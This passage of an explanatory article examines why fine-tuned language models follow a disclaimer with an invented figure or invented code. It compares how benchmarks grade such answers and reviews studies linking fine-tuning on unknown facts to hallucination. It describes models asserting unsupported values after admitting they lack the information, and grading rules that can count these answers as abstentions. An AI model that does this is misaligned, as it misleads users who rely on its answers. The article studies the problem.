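# Invented figures after a disclaimer in fine-tuned language models, and whether output limits remove or hide them

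## How a fine-tuned model comes to answer a question it cannot answer

When a user asks a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a fact, the model sometimes outputs a disclaimer that it lacks the information and then gives an answer anyway, often a specific number or date. In a made-up example, a user asks for a small private company's 2019 revenue, and the model generates this reply: "I don't have access to this company's accounts. Its 2019 revenue was about $4.2 million." That figure was not in the user's message or in the text used to train the model.

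The words "I don't have access to this company's accounts" are a disclaimer, meaning a statement that the model lacks the information, access or certainty needed to answer the question. The $4.2 million is an invented figure. Researchers usually classify invented figures as hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the falsehoods are confident. The revenue answer fits that definition awkwardly because it opens by disclaiming all confidence, then gives a figure as specific as one copied from a filing.

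In the strict sense, an abstention is an answer that declines to supply the missing information and gives no figure for it. The model would have abstained if it had stopped after "accounts". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the word more loosely and allows for "partial abstention". Its example closely resembles the revenue answer: "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..."

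In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) call a question unanswerable when the training data lack the information needed to answer it. They could check this because they used Pythia, a model whose training text is public. An earlier criterion treated a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7% of the questions it marked unanswerable had answers in the training data. So a fact that a model gets wrong may still have been in its training data, and a wrong answer alone is not enough evidence that a figure was invented. The revenue example assumes that the information is nowhere in the training data.

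### Writing one token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or a part of a long one. For the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it, and feeds the lengthened text back in. Kalai and colleagues write the probability of a whole passage as a product:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

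The bar means "given". Every factor depends on all the earlier words, including those the model itself produced a moment before.

In the revenue answer, the disclaimer affects what follows only as part of the text the model continues. No step in the procedure checks for a disclaimer and then blocks digits. The disclaimer does change the probabilities of what comes next, so the answer may end, refer the user to a company register, or continue with an estimate. But once the model has written "Its 2019 revenue was about $", nearly all the probability is on digits, whether or not the model has any basis for a figure.

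*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, warns against blaming the opening words of an answer for everything. Any probability distribution over texts implies a distribution of continuations for every opening, and the paper's argument that models must make some errors does not depend on word-by-word writing. Token-by-token generation explains how a figure can follow a disclaimer in the same response, but not why the model has no better answer to give.

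A model generates the disclaimer the same way it generates the figure, and the disclaimer can also be wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared how accurate models were on facts tied to particular dates with how often they claimed to know such facts. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o were substantially more accurate than their claims implied. Two Qwen models scored near chance but still claimed knowledge up to 2024.

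### Pretraining, fine-tuning and small add-ons

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the real next token becomes more probable. OpenAI points out that nobody labels the statements in that text true or false, so the model learns what text looks like. That is enough to learn spelling, which follows recurring patterns, but a small company's revenue follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower bound on errors for facts of this kind in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Later stages of training reduce these errors but don't eliminate them.

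Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer, and continue training on the pairs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, state the objective compactly. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training maximises the sum, over all the tokens of all the answers, of

log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning aims to make each token of an example answer more probable, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. This objective treats a disclaimer like any other text to imitate. This is one reason fine-tuning can teach a model to produce both "I don't have access" and "$4.2 million" in the same answer. The same objective can also teach abstention. Wen and colleagues describe a project that replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model abstained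 better afterwards, though other studies in their survey found that such training also makes models refuse questions they could have answered.

Reinforcement learning from ratings trains a model on answers it writes itself. People, or another model, compare several answers to one prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters would prefer. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters who prefer a helpful-looking number to "I don't know" would therefore make the model more likely to give one. Kusuma and colleagues, following an earlier method, built their comparisons from ten sampled answers per question. They ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" when the training data contained the information, and "I don't know" above an incorrect answer when it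 didn't. They used these comparisons to train a reward model that picked the best of ten candidate answers, without further changes to the main model. Separately, they used them for direct preference optimization, which adjusts the main model's weights from the comparisons without a reward model.

Many fine-tuned models, particularly those that small teams make, differ from their parent only by a small add-on. The usual technique is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced. A model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each such matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that an input x yields

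h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so the add-on holds 65,536 weights. B starts at zero, so the add-on has no effect before training. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of about 10,000, and the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

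LoRA determines which weights change, but what the model learns still depends on the examples or ratings. LoRA is practical for studying invented figures because subtracting BA restores the parent model exactly. An evaluator can ask both models the revenue question under identical conditions and attribute the difference in how often they invent figures to the fine-tuning.

### How an answer ends

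Every vocabulary includes a stop token, which ends the answer when the software picks it. The model assigns it a probability at each step, like any other token. In the revenue answer, the stop token and "Its" are both candidates right after "accounts." If the software picks the stop token, the answer is an abstention, but if it picks "Its," a figure will probably follow.

Fine-tuned models have learned to end their answers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) let models write up to 4,000 tokens and counted how often they reached that limit. Fine-tuned models reached it in 0.00% of cases in almost every setting, and models with only pretraining reached it in at most about 4%.

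With a hard cap, the operator sets a maximum number of output tokens, and the software cuts the answer off there, even in mid-sentence. The model receives no information about the cap. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that a response is labeled "end_turn" if the model finished naturally and "max_tokens" if it reached the cap. OpenAI's interface has an equivalent field, with the values "stop" and "length".

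A brevity instruction differs from an output cap because it is part of the prompt, so the model can adapt to it. One sample request on OpenAI's help page about response length uses both, asking for a summary of about 80 words and capping the output at 120 tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an intermediate setting for long tasks with many steps, in which the model receives a running countdown and uses it to pace its work. The documentation calls the countdown a soft hint and relies on the cap to enforce the limit.

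With a hard cap of about a dozen tokens on the answer to the revenue question, the user sees the disclaimer and perhaps a word or two more. The cap cuts off the answer before the $4.2 million figure appears, but it doesn't change the probabilities that would have produced that figure.

### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation measures a behaviour by sending prompts to a model under output settings such as the cap, using a grader to label each answer, and computing a rate from the labels. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

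The prompt in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) orders the model always to answer and, if unsure, to provide its "best single answer", so a model that invents a figure is close to following instructions. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and requested a date only "if you know". The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, which is much stronger evidence of a disposition to invent.

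Output settings can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped the answers of an unmodified model, Qwen3-4B, at 2,048 tokens. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 62.4 to 31.9, and 93.3% of the answers hit the cap. Reasoning problems are very different from questions about company revenues, but the weights were identical in both runs. A careful evaluator therefore records how each answer ended. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports an evaluation that had kept only the text, so the researchers had to infer truncation afterwards, counting an answer as cut off if its length came within 8 tokens of the limit.

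The grader is often another language model with written instructions, which may not distinguish the revenue answer from a wrong figure given without a disclaimer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used test of 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each. Its grader marks every response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong statement counts as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged", so the results cannot show how often a wrong figure followed a disclaimer. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take audio, has a similar rule that "a hedge is not a withdrawal", though a figure the model does withdraw is not counted against it.

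Other graders could fail to flag the revenue answer as an error. For models without an explicit refusal signal, Kusuma and colleagues detect refusals by measuring how closely a response resembles a list of stock refusal phrases. An answer that is mostly disclaimer might well be counted as a refusal even though it contains the $4.2 million figure. Wen and colleagues note that some systems use a threshold to classify partial abstention as either full compliance or full refusal, so the same answer could add to the error rate or the abstention rate, depending on the threshold.

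Then comes the arithmetic. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it answers almost three times as many of all the questions wrongly. The gap is much narrower among only the questions each model attempted, where o4-mini's error rate is about 76% and the other model's is about 54%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, reports several such measures side by side and observes that plain accuracy rewards guessing, while accuracy on attempted questions rewards hedging.

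The rate of invented figures after disclaimers can be calculated as a share of all unanswerable questions or only of answers that contain a disclaimer. If the output format accepts only a number, no answer can contain a disclaimer, so the second denominator is zero and the rate is undefined, no matter how many revenue figures the model invents.

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives answers like the revenue one to 30 of 100 unanswerable questions, and to none of them once the evaluator imposes a short length cap or a strict format. If the weights are the same, only the test has changed. The result is harder to interpret when, as is common, a developer retrains the model, shortens its answers in the same release, and reports a zero. That zero is equally consistent with a model that has stopped inventing revenues and one that would still invent them if its answers could run past the cap.

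## What counts as an invented figure after a disclaimer

The rate an evaluation reports depends on which answers it counts. The revenue answer is a fabrication after a disclaimer because it meets three conditions:

1. The disclaimer covers the item the user asked for.
2. A specific value for that same item follows the disclaimer.
3. Nothing in the input or in the model's knowledge supports the value.

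The user asked for the 2019 revenue. The model said it had no access to the accounts that would contain it, then gave a value anyway, with nothing to base it on. That value counts as an invented figure after a disclaimer, and so does a date, name or quotation made up in the same way.

A small hedge counts as a disclaimer if it states a lack of certainty, as "I'm not sure, but" does. "About" doesn't count, because it only marks the figure as rounded. "Probably" on its own presents the figure as likely to be right, so it doesn't count here either, though other evaluators could reasonably include it and would get a different rate.

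### Five variants of the revenue answer

| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Its 2019 revenue was about $4.2 million." | Bare fabrication |
| "I don't have access to this company's accounts. The company register may have them." | Abstention |
| "Its 2019 revenue was about $4.2 million. I can't verify this, so please check the accounts." | Invented figure with a late warning |
| "I haven't seen the company's 2020 accounts. Its 2019 revenue was about $4.2 million." | Bare fabrication, because the disclaimer is about another year |
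| "I don't have access to the accounts, but revenue was probably $3 to 5 million, judging by headcount." | Legitimate estimate if the headcount is real, otherwise a fabrication after a disclaimer |

The late warning is a separate case from the revenue answer, even though the reader ends up with the same two pieces of information. In the revenue answer, the disclaimer was already in the text when the model generated the figure. With a late warning the figure came first, so the answer is no evidence of what the model does after disclaiming. A hard cap also removes the figure from the revenue answer, but it removes only the warning from the other answer.

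The headcount answer is the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose the user had mentioned that the company employed 25 people. If similar companies take in $120,000 to $200,000 per employee, 25 employees imply $3 to 5 million, and a reader who doubts the estimate can redo the calculation. The answer states its basis, and its wide range reflects how imprecise an estimate from headcount is. But if the user never mentioned staff and the training data contain nothing about them, the range has no more support than the $4.2 million figure did. The wording is identical in both cases, so a grader who sees only the answer can't tell them apart.

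Giving a range instead of a single number does not by itself show that a model was careful. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on questions about rooms the agents had seen on video. One of the answers the researchers list as unfounded gave a ceiling height of "approximately 8 to 9 feet".

The third condition depends on whether the model had support for the figure, not on whether the figure is true. Even if the company's revenue had been $4.2 million, the model would still have guessed. This condition is also the hardest to check. For a real company, an evaluator would have to search the training data, as Kusuma and colleagues did with Pythia. Most developers don't publish their training data, so it is easier to ask about things that don't exist.

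### Disclaimers followed by invented code

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy and attached a one-sentence memo to each, giving the reason. Some are mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly using a fixed amount of memory. Others name software that nobody has published. For example, the package serde_ultra has never appeared in the public registry for the Rust language, so any code that imports it is invented. Another 91 requests were controls, near-copies of the impossible ones edited to make a solution possible.

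The researchers gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 6.7 billion and 671 billion weights. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each response with access to the memo. On the impossible requests, 54% of responses were hallucinations, 31% were refusals, and the other 15% were sound answers, such as code that used the correct name of a misspelled package. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 controls, so the refusals didn't come from general caution.

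Dasu and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | Writes complete code with no caveat | 66% |
| Hedged compliance | Warns that the thing may not exist or the task may be impossible, then writes the code | 19% |
| Task substitution | Quietly solves a different task or drops a constraint | 13% |
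| Degenerate output | Returns placeholders, repeated text or nothing, sometimes after using up its token budget | 1.5% |

Hedged compliance closely resembles the revenue answer, but the model invents code instead of a figure. The caveat is also often about the world ("this can't be done"), while the revenue disclaimer is about the model's own access. A model that calls a task impossible and then completes it contradicts itself more plainly than one that says it lacks access and then offers a number.

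The study also includes an example of a caveat that covers the wrong item. When asked to compile a program with a Rust option that doesn't exist, the model gpt-oss 120B described the option as unstable and said it needed an experimental version of the compiler. It then supplied installation commands and a troubleshooting table. The caveat concerns the option's stability and assumes that the option exists. Dasu and colleagues present the response as confident fabrication, and applying the first condition would give the same result.

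Hallucinations made up 54% of responses to impossible requests, and 19% of those hallucinations were hedged compliance, so hedged compliance made up about 10% of all responses. Refusals made up 31%. Of the responses in which a model either refused or hedged, about one in four therefore went on to give the invented code.

Hedged compliance made up 4% of hallucinations in the two oldest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, and 29% in the three models that hallucinated least. Part of that rise occurs because the better models had far fewer hallucinations overall. The two oldest hallucinated on 90% and 84% of the impossible requests, and the best three on 23% to 29%. As a share of all impossible requests, hedged compliance roughly doubled, from about 3.5% to 7.6%.

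Dasu and colleagues think models improve in two stages. A model first learns to detect that something is wrong with a request, so it adds a caveat to code that it would previously have written without one. Later, it refuses to write the code. Response lengths fit this explanation. The median hedged response was 3,011 characters long, close to the median refusal (2,953) and well above the median confident fabrication (2,239).

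The reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The study compares 17 models and follows none of them through training. The correlation between hallucinating less and hedging more was −0.46, with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The twelve smaller models also ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits while the five largest ran at full precision, so size and precision varied together. If the two-stage account is right, though, a developer whose training is working could see fabrications after a disclaimer become more common before they become rarer.

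The behaviour labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand, and the judge agreed with those labels 94% of the time on whether a response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. On the 42 responses that both labelled as hallucinations, they agreed about the behaviour only 67% of the time. Dasu and colleagues describe the behaviour results as "indicative rather than exact". The 54% is therefore much more reliable than the 19%, and the agreement figure alone doesn't show whether the 19% is too high or too low.

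Wording greatly affected the hallucination rate, which was 64% for requests for an example for internal documentation and 43% for requests from someone learning the language. The models also tended to fabricate more often when a request looked ordinary. They fabricated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, and on 94% of requests for a correctly spelled but nonexistent package in npm, the main registry for JavaScript. A question about a small company's revenue looks ordinary, which is a reason to expect fabrication there too, although this study did not test revenue questions.

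### How graders label a disclaimer followed by a figure

Dasu and colleagues count responses that call a task impossible and then complete it as hallucinations. Under other benchmarks, much the same text would count as an abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Its definition of abstention includes "communicating uncertainty or caveats" and allows partial answers. Under the judge's instructions, a direct answer isn't an abstention if it comes "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty", so an answer with enough caveats can count as one, and the judge has to decide how many are enough. For questions whose answers change with time, the instructions explicitly allow an approximate answer plus a disclaimer about the model's knowledge cutoff to count. The judge, which was right 88%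 of the time, can only answer yes or no, while the human annotators who checked it could label a response a partial abstention.

Wu and colleagues gave their judge instructions that begin almost word for word like AbstentionBench's but contain the opposite rule. A response is not an abstention if it offers "any candidate answer", even with low confidence or hedging. Their list of common non-abstentions includes an answer to one reasonable interpretation "with a disclaimer". This rule is much closer to the strict sense of abstention than AbstentionBench's.

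*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination across nine tasks, detects abstention with a list of phrases that includes "I don't", "Unfortunately," and "I'm sorry". A response that uses any of them counts as an abstention, whatever else it contains. One of the tasks asks about a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. A model could reply "I don't have a record of the conversation, but they met in Basel in 1871" and receive full credit for refusing.

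The phrase list also makes the label depend on trivial wording. "I don't have access to this company's accounts" contains a listed phrase, while "I can't access this company's accounts" doesn't. On tasks where a model is supposed to answer, HALOGEN computes its hallucination score only over responses that don't abstain, so an invented figure after a listed phrase would not count toward that score.

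SimpleQA, from Wei and colleagues, ignores hedges when grading both right and wrong answers. The grading template reprinted in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) permits "hedging and guessing" if the response contains the full correct answer and nothing that contradicts it. A lucky guess after a disclaimer therefore counts as correct, even though it meets all three conditions of the definition.

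Other researchers have borrowed SimpleQA's three grades, some with different rules. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) keeps the original rule on hedged errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) also marks a hedged answer incorrect if it commits to a wrong value, but it marks as "not attempted" an answer that lists several candidates without choosing one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is stricter and counts even a random guess as an attempt. One of the grading prompts in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) likewise treats an answer that starts with doubt as committed to any value it then gives.

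*Cortex* (2026) uses a short grading prompt under the SimpleQA name. A response counts as not attempted if the model "says it does not know" and as incorrect if the answer is wrong. The revenue answer fits both descriptions, and the prompt gives neither priority.

AA-Omniscience, a widely cited hallucination benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is more lenient. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models are told to give only the answer, or to make clear that they don't know it. In a worked example in the grading prompt, about who came up with a philosophical thought experiment, the response disclaims knowledge and adds that "it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The correct label is "not attempted", because the response states that the model doesn't know. The revenue answer would probably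 get the same label, but a grader might still mark it incorrect because it asserts a single figure, while the sample response suggests two possible names.

That label feeds straight into the benchmark's headline measure:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

If a model gave 100 answers like the revenue one, its hallucination rate would be 0% if they were labeled "not attempted" and 100% if they were labeled "incorrect".

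As of December 2026, the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4% for two Google models (Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort) and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a small model. In the first version, Jackson and colleagues reported 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The questions have changed since then, so the two versions' rates aren't directly comparable. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

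A model can also lead the benchmark with a fairly high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. In the original version, the net score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If that still holds, Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. None of these numbers measures how often a disclaimer came before an invented answer. If the current grader follows the 2025 example, some of those answers are counted as "not attempted".

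We can compare all of these rules on the original answer: "I don't have access to this company's accounts. Its 2019 revenue was about $4.2 million." Suppose the evaluator has obtained the accounts and knows that the revenue was $6.8 million.

| Grading rule | Label | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues (AbstentionBench) | Probably abstention | Whether one disclaimer is caveat enough |
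| Ravichander and colleagues (HALOGEN) | Abstention | The words "I don't" |
| Wu and colleagues | Not an abstention | It offers a candidate answer |
| Dasu and colleagues, applied to figures | Hallucination (hedged compliance) | Invention follows the caveat |
| Wei and colleagues (SimpleQA) | Incorrect | The figure is wrong |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Incorrect | It commits to one wrong value |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Incorrect | Any guess is an attempt |
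| *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* | Judged on the figure, so incorrect | Doubt doesn't undo a commitment |
| *Cortex* | Incorrect or not attempted | Nothing in the prompt |
| Jackson and colleagues (AA-Omniscience) | Probably not attempted | It states a lack of knowledge |

Only the code study has a label that separates an invented figure after a disclaimer from both a plain error and a plain refusal. The other studies count such an answer as one or the other, so readers can't tell from the published scores how often it occurs. To count these answers, an evaluator has to record separately whether the answer disclaims the requested item and whether it then gives an unsupported value for it, because a single three-way grade can't record both.

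A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on how researchers count answers that come with a reservation. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation*, a page from a German infection-research centre, describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. When the researchers counted only moderate or extensive hallucinations, the rates ran from 0% for the best models to about 65% for the worst. When they also counted answers in which the model said its knowledge was limited, as partial hallucinations, the range became roughly 0.5% to 92%. This is only a related behaviour, because declaring limited knowledge of a species isn't the same as inventing a figure about it.

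### Whether readers rely on the figure

The lenient rules would do less harm if readers discounted any figure that followed a disclaimer, and some evidence suggests they do so a little. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. People can still rely on a model considerably after such phrases, however. The paper also describes a study in which an AI persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

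Their own experiment suggests why people might welcome an invented figure anyway. They showed 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI system that contained correct answers, hallucinations and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it only when refusals were infrequent. Participants also rated the definite answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

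The experiment compared hallucinations with refusals and didn't combine the two in one answer. The earlier research on hedges is closer to this case, but "I'm not sure, but..." is softer than a flat statement that the model has no access to the accounts. A reader might take the flat statement as a reason to ignore the $4.2 million, or might equally take it as a sign of honesty and trust the figure more. Neither line of research shows which reaction is more common.

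## Why fine-tuning can teach both the disclaimer and the figure

The revenue answer joins a sentence about missing accounts to a number, and a model could learn either one without the other. One explanation of how a model learns both starts from three premises:

1. Fine-tuning on answers that the model could not have known teaches it to supply specifics it has no support for.
2. Fine-tuning teaches what an answer of a given kind should contain, and the model then fills in that content whether or not the input provides it.
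3. Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know" rewards guessing.

If all three are true, they explain the $4.2 million figure, but not why the model first said it had no access to the accounts. Explaining that requires a further, much more speculative assumption about what training rewards.

### Training on answers the model could not have known

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a question about a small company's revenue, with the correct figure copied from its accounts. If that figure never appeared in the pretraining text, the model can't derive it from what it has learned, but training still makes its digits more probable. Since at least 2021, researchers have worried that such examples teach a model to produce figures in general, whether or not it has learned the correct ones.

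Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of such examples on Google's PaLM 2-M, using short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To separate known facts from unknown ones, they asked the model each question after 10 different sets of example questions, and for each set took its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

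The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had picked up few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well:

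accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. A model that has fully learned an all-known set should score about 44%, and one that has fully learned a half-unknown set about 36%. Even on questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, its accuracy was only 56% after 50 passes over only unknown facts, compared with 96% after the shorter training.

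Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, so their result is about wrong answers in general. Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to the revenue answer, where a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer. As *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their finding, the model's responses imitate those that accompanied unknown examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses contained confident figures, the model will give a confident figure for an unfamiliar company. By the same logic, examples that contain a disclaimer followed by a figure should teach the model to produce both. This extrapolates from Kang and colleagues' result, but it is plausible because developers often fine-tune on answers written by other language models, which may already follow disclaimers with invented figures.

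Later work adds some detail about how the wrong answers arise. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also cites a 2025 experiment in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. *PRISM* (2026) cites Ghosal and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model's answer depend less on the particular subject. The model then gives a generic, plausible answer, sometimes even though the right one is still stored in its weights.

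The best recent evidence comes from ordinary chatbot training data. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of the factual claims in 3,468 crowd-written exchanges were known to Qwen3-4B, a small model with only pretraining. A stronger model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim, and Qwen3-4B answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions drew an answer that supported it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicted it. About a fifth of the factual claims were unknown to the model, even though nobody had designed the dataset to contain obscure facts.

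They then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 1,777 ordinary answers to start from and the same number of refusals, 302. Only the mix of known and unknown claims in the ordinary answers was meant to differ. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported in the rest | Number of supported claims |
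|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were fine-tuned on 302 examples of declining to answer, but two of them hardly ever declined. Adding "I don't know" examples to a fine-tuning set may do little to make a model decline if the other examples still contain claims about things the model hasn't learned.

The table also shows that the cautious model produced far fewer true claims than the model in the middle row. Nearly all the change happens between 100% and 50%, and almost none between 50% and 0%. The number of claims per training answer also fell with the known share, from 16.5 to 12.6, because unknown claims are rarer. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on a single model and dataset.

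A more serious objection comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), who doubt that a learned habit of answering causes the original effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they reproduced the effect in newer models. Accuracy on facts the model had known fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned unknown ones, and held steady when training included only known facts.

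In one experiment, researchers invented places, assigned each to a real country, and trained a model on these facts. Some of the names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points after training on the name-like places and by at most 4 after training on the codes. In a smaller run with 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 and 2.1 points, and names with one or two code fragments mixed in caused losses between those two. This suggests that training on unknown facts doesn't simply teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows, because then the codes should have done as much damage as the names.

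Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between facts that share the same weights. In their simplified account, one training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The vectors k_new and k_old are the model's representations of the two subjects, u_y and u_a are the output directions for answer y and for the new fact's answer, and ū averages those directions over the answers the model currently predicts. The angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece. A random code's representation has little in common with Milan's, so the last factor is small and the model mostly still places Milan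 in Italy.

This is a strong objection to reading Gekhman and colleagues' result as a learned habit. It is a weaker objection to the premise itself, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right. A habit of answering everything would not lower the model's score on such a test, since the model has the right answers to give. The habit would show up on questions the model could never answer, which the test did not include. Becker and colleagues' refusal counts come closer to measuring it. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same model. Interference might even determine which figure the model invents if an unfamiliar company has a name like one in the fine-tuning data, although none of these studies tested that.

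### Learning what a financial summary contains

All the information needed for a summary is in the source text, so a difficult question can't explain invented figures in the summary. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that fine-tuning produced invented figures in summaries at very high rates.

The researchers started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open-weight model that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing: summaries, lists of key points and lists of risk factors. A second version also received about 500 questions and answers on financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. They trained both with a low-memory form of LoRA in a single pass through the data. They used no reinforcement learning, so no rater or grader rewarded the models' answers.

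The test consisted of 240 texts to summarise, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports US companies submit to regulators. Half the texts gave absolute amounts. The other half gave none, though some had percentages. An automatic detector looked for amounts with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion", that it couldn't trace to the input. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one such amount.

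| Input | Original model | Tuned on financial writing | Tuned on writing, concepts and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real filings, no amounts (40) | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real filings, with amounts (40) | 35% | 90% | 85% |
| All inputs (240) | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

The abstract gives the last model's rate as 98%, but the results tables consistently give 90.8%, or 218 of 240 summaries. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the original model's rate, which appears as 5.4%, as 5.8% and as 15 of 240 summaries, which would be 6.3%. The last model's rate is far higher than the original model's whichever figures are used.

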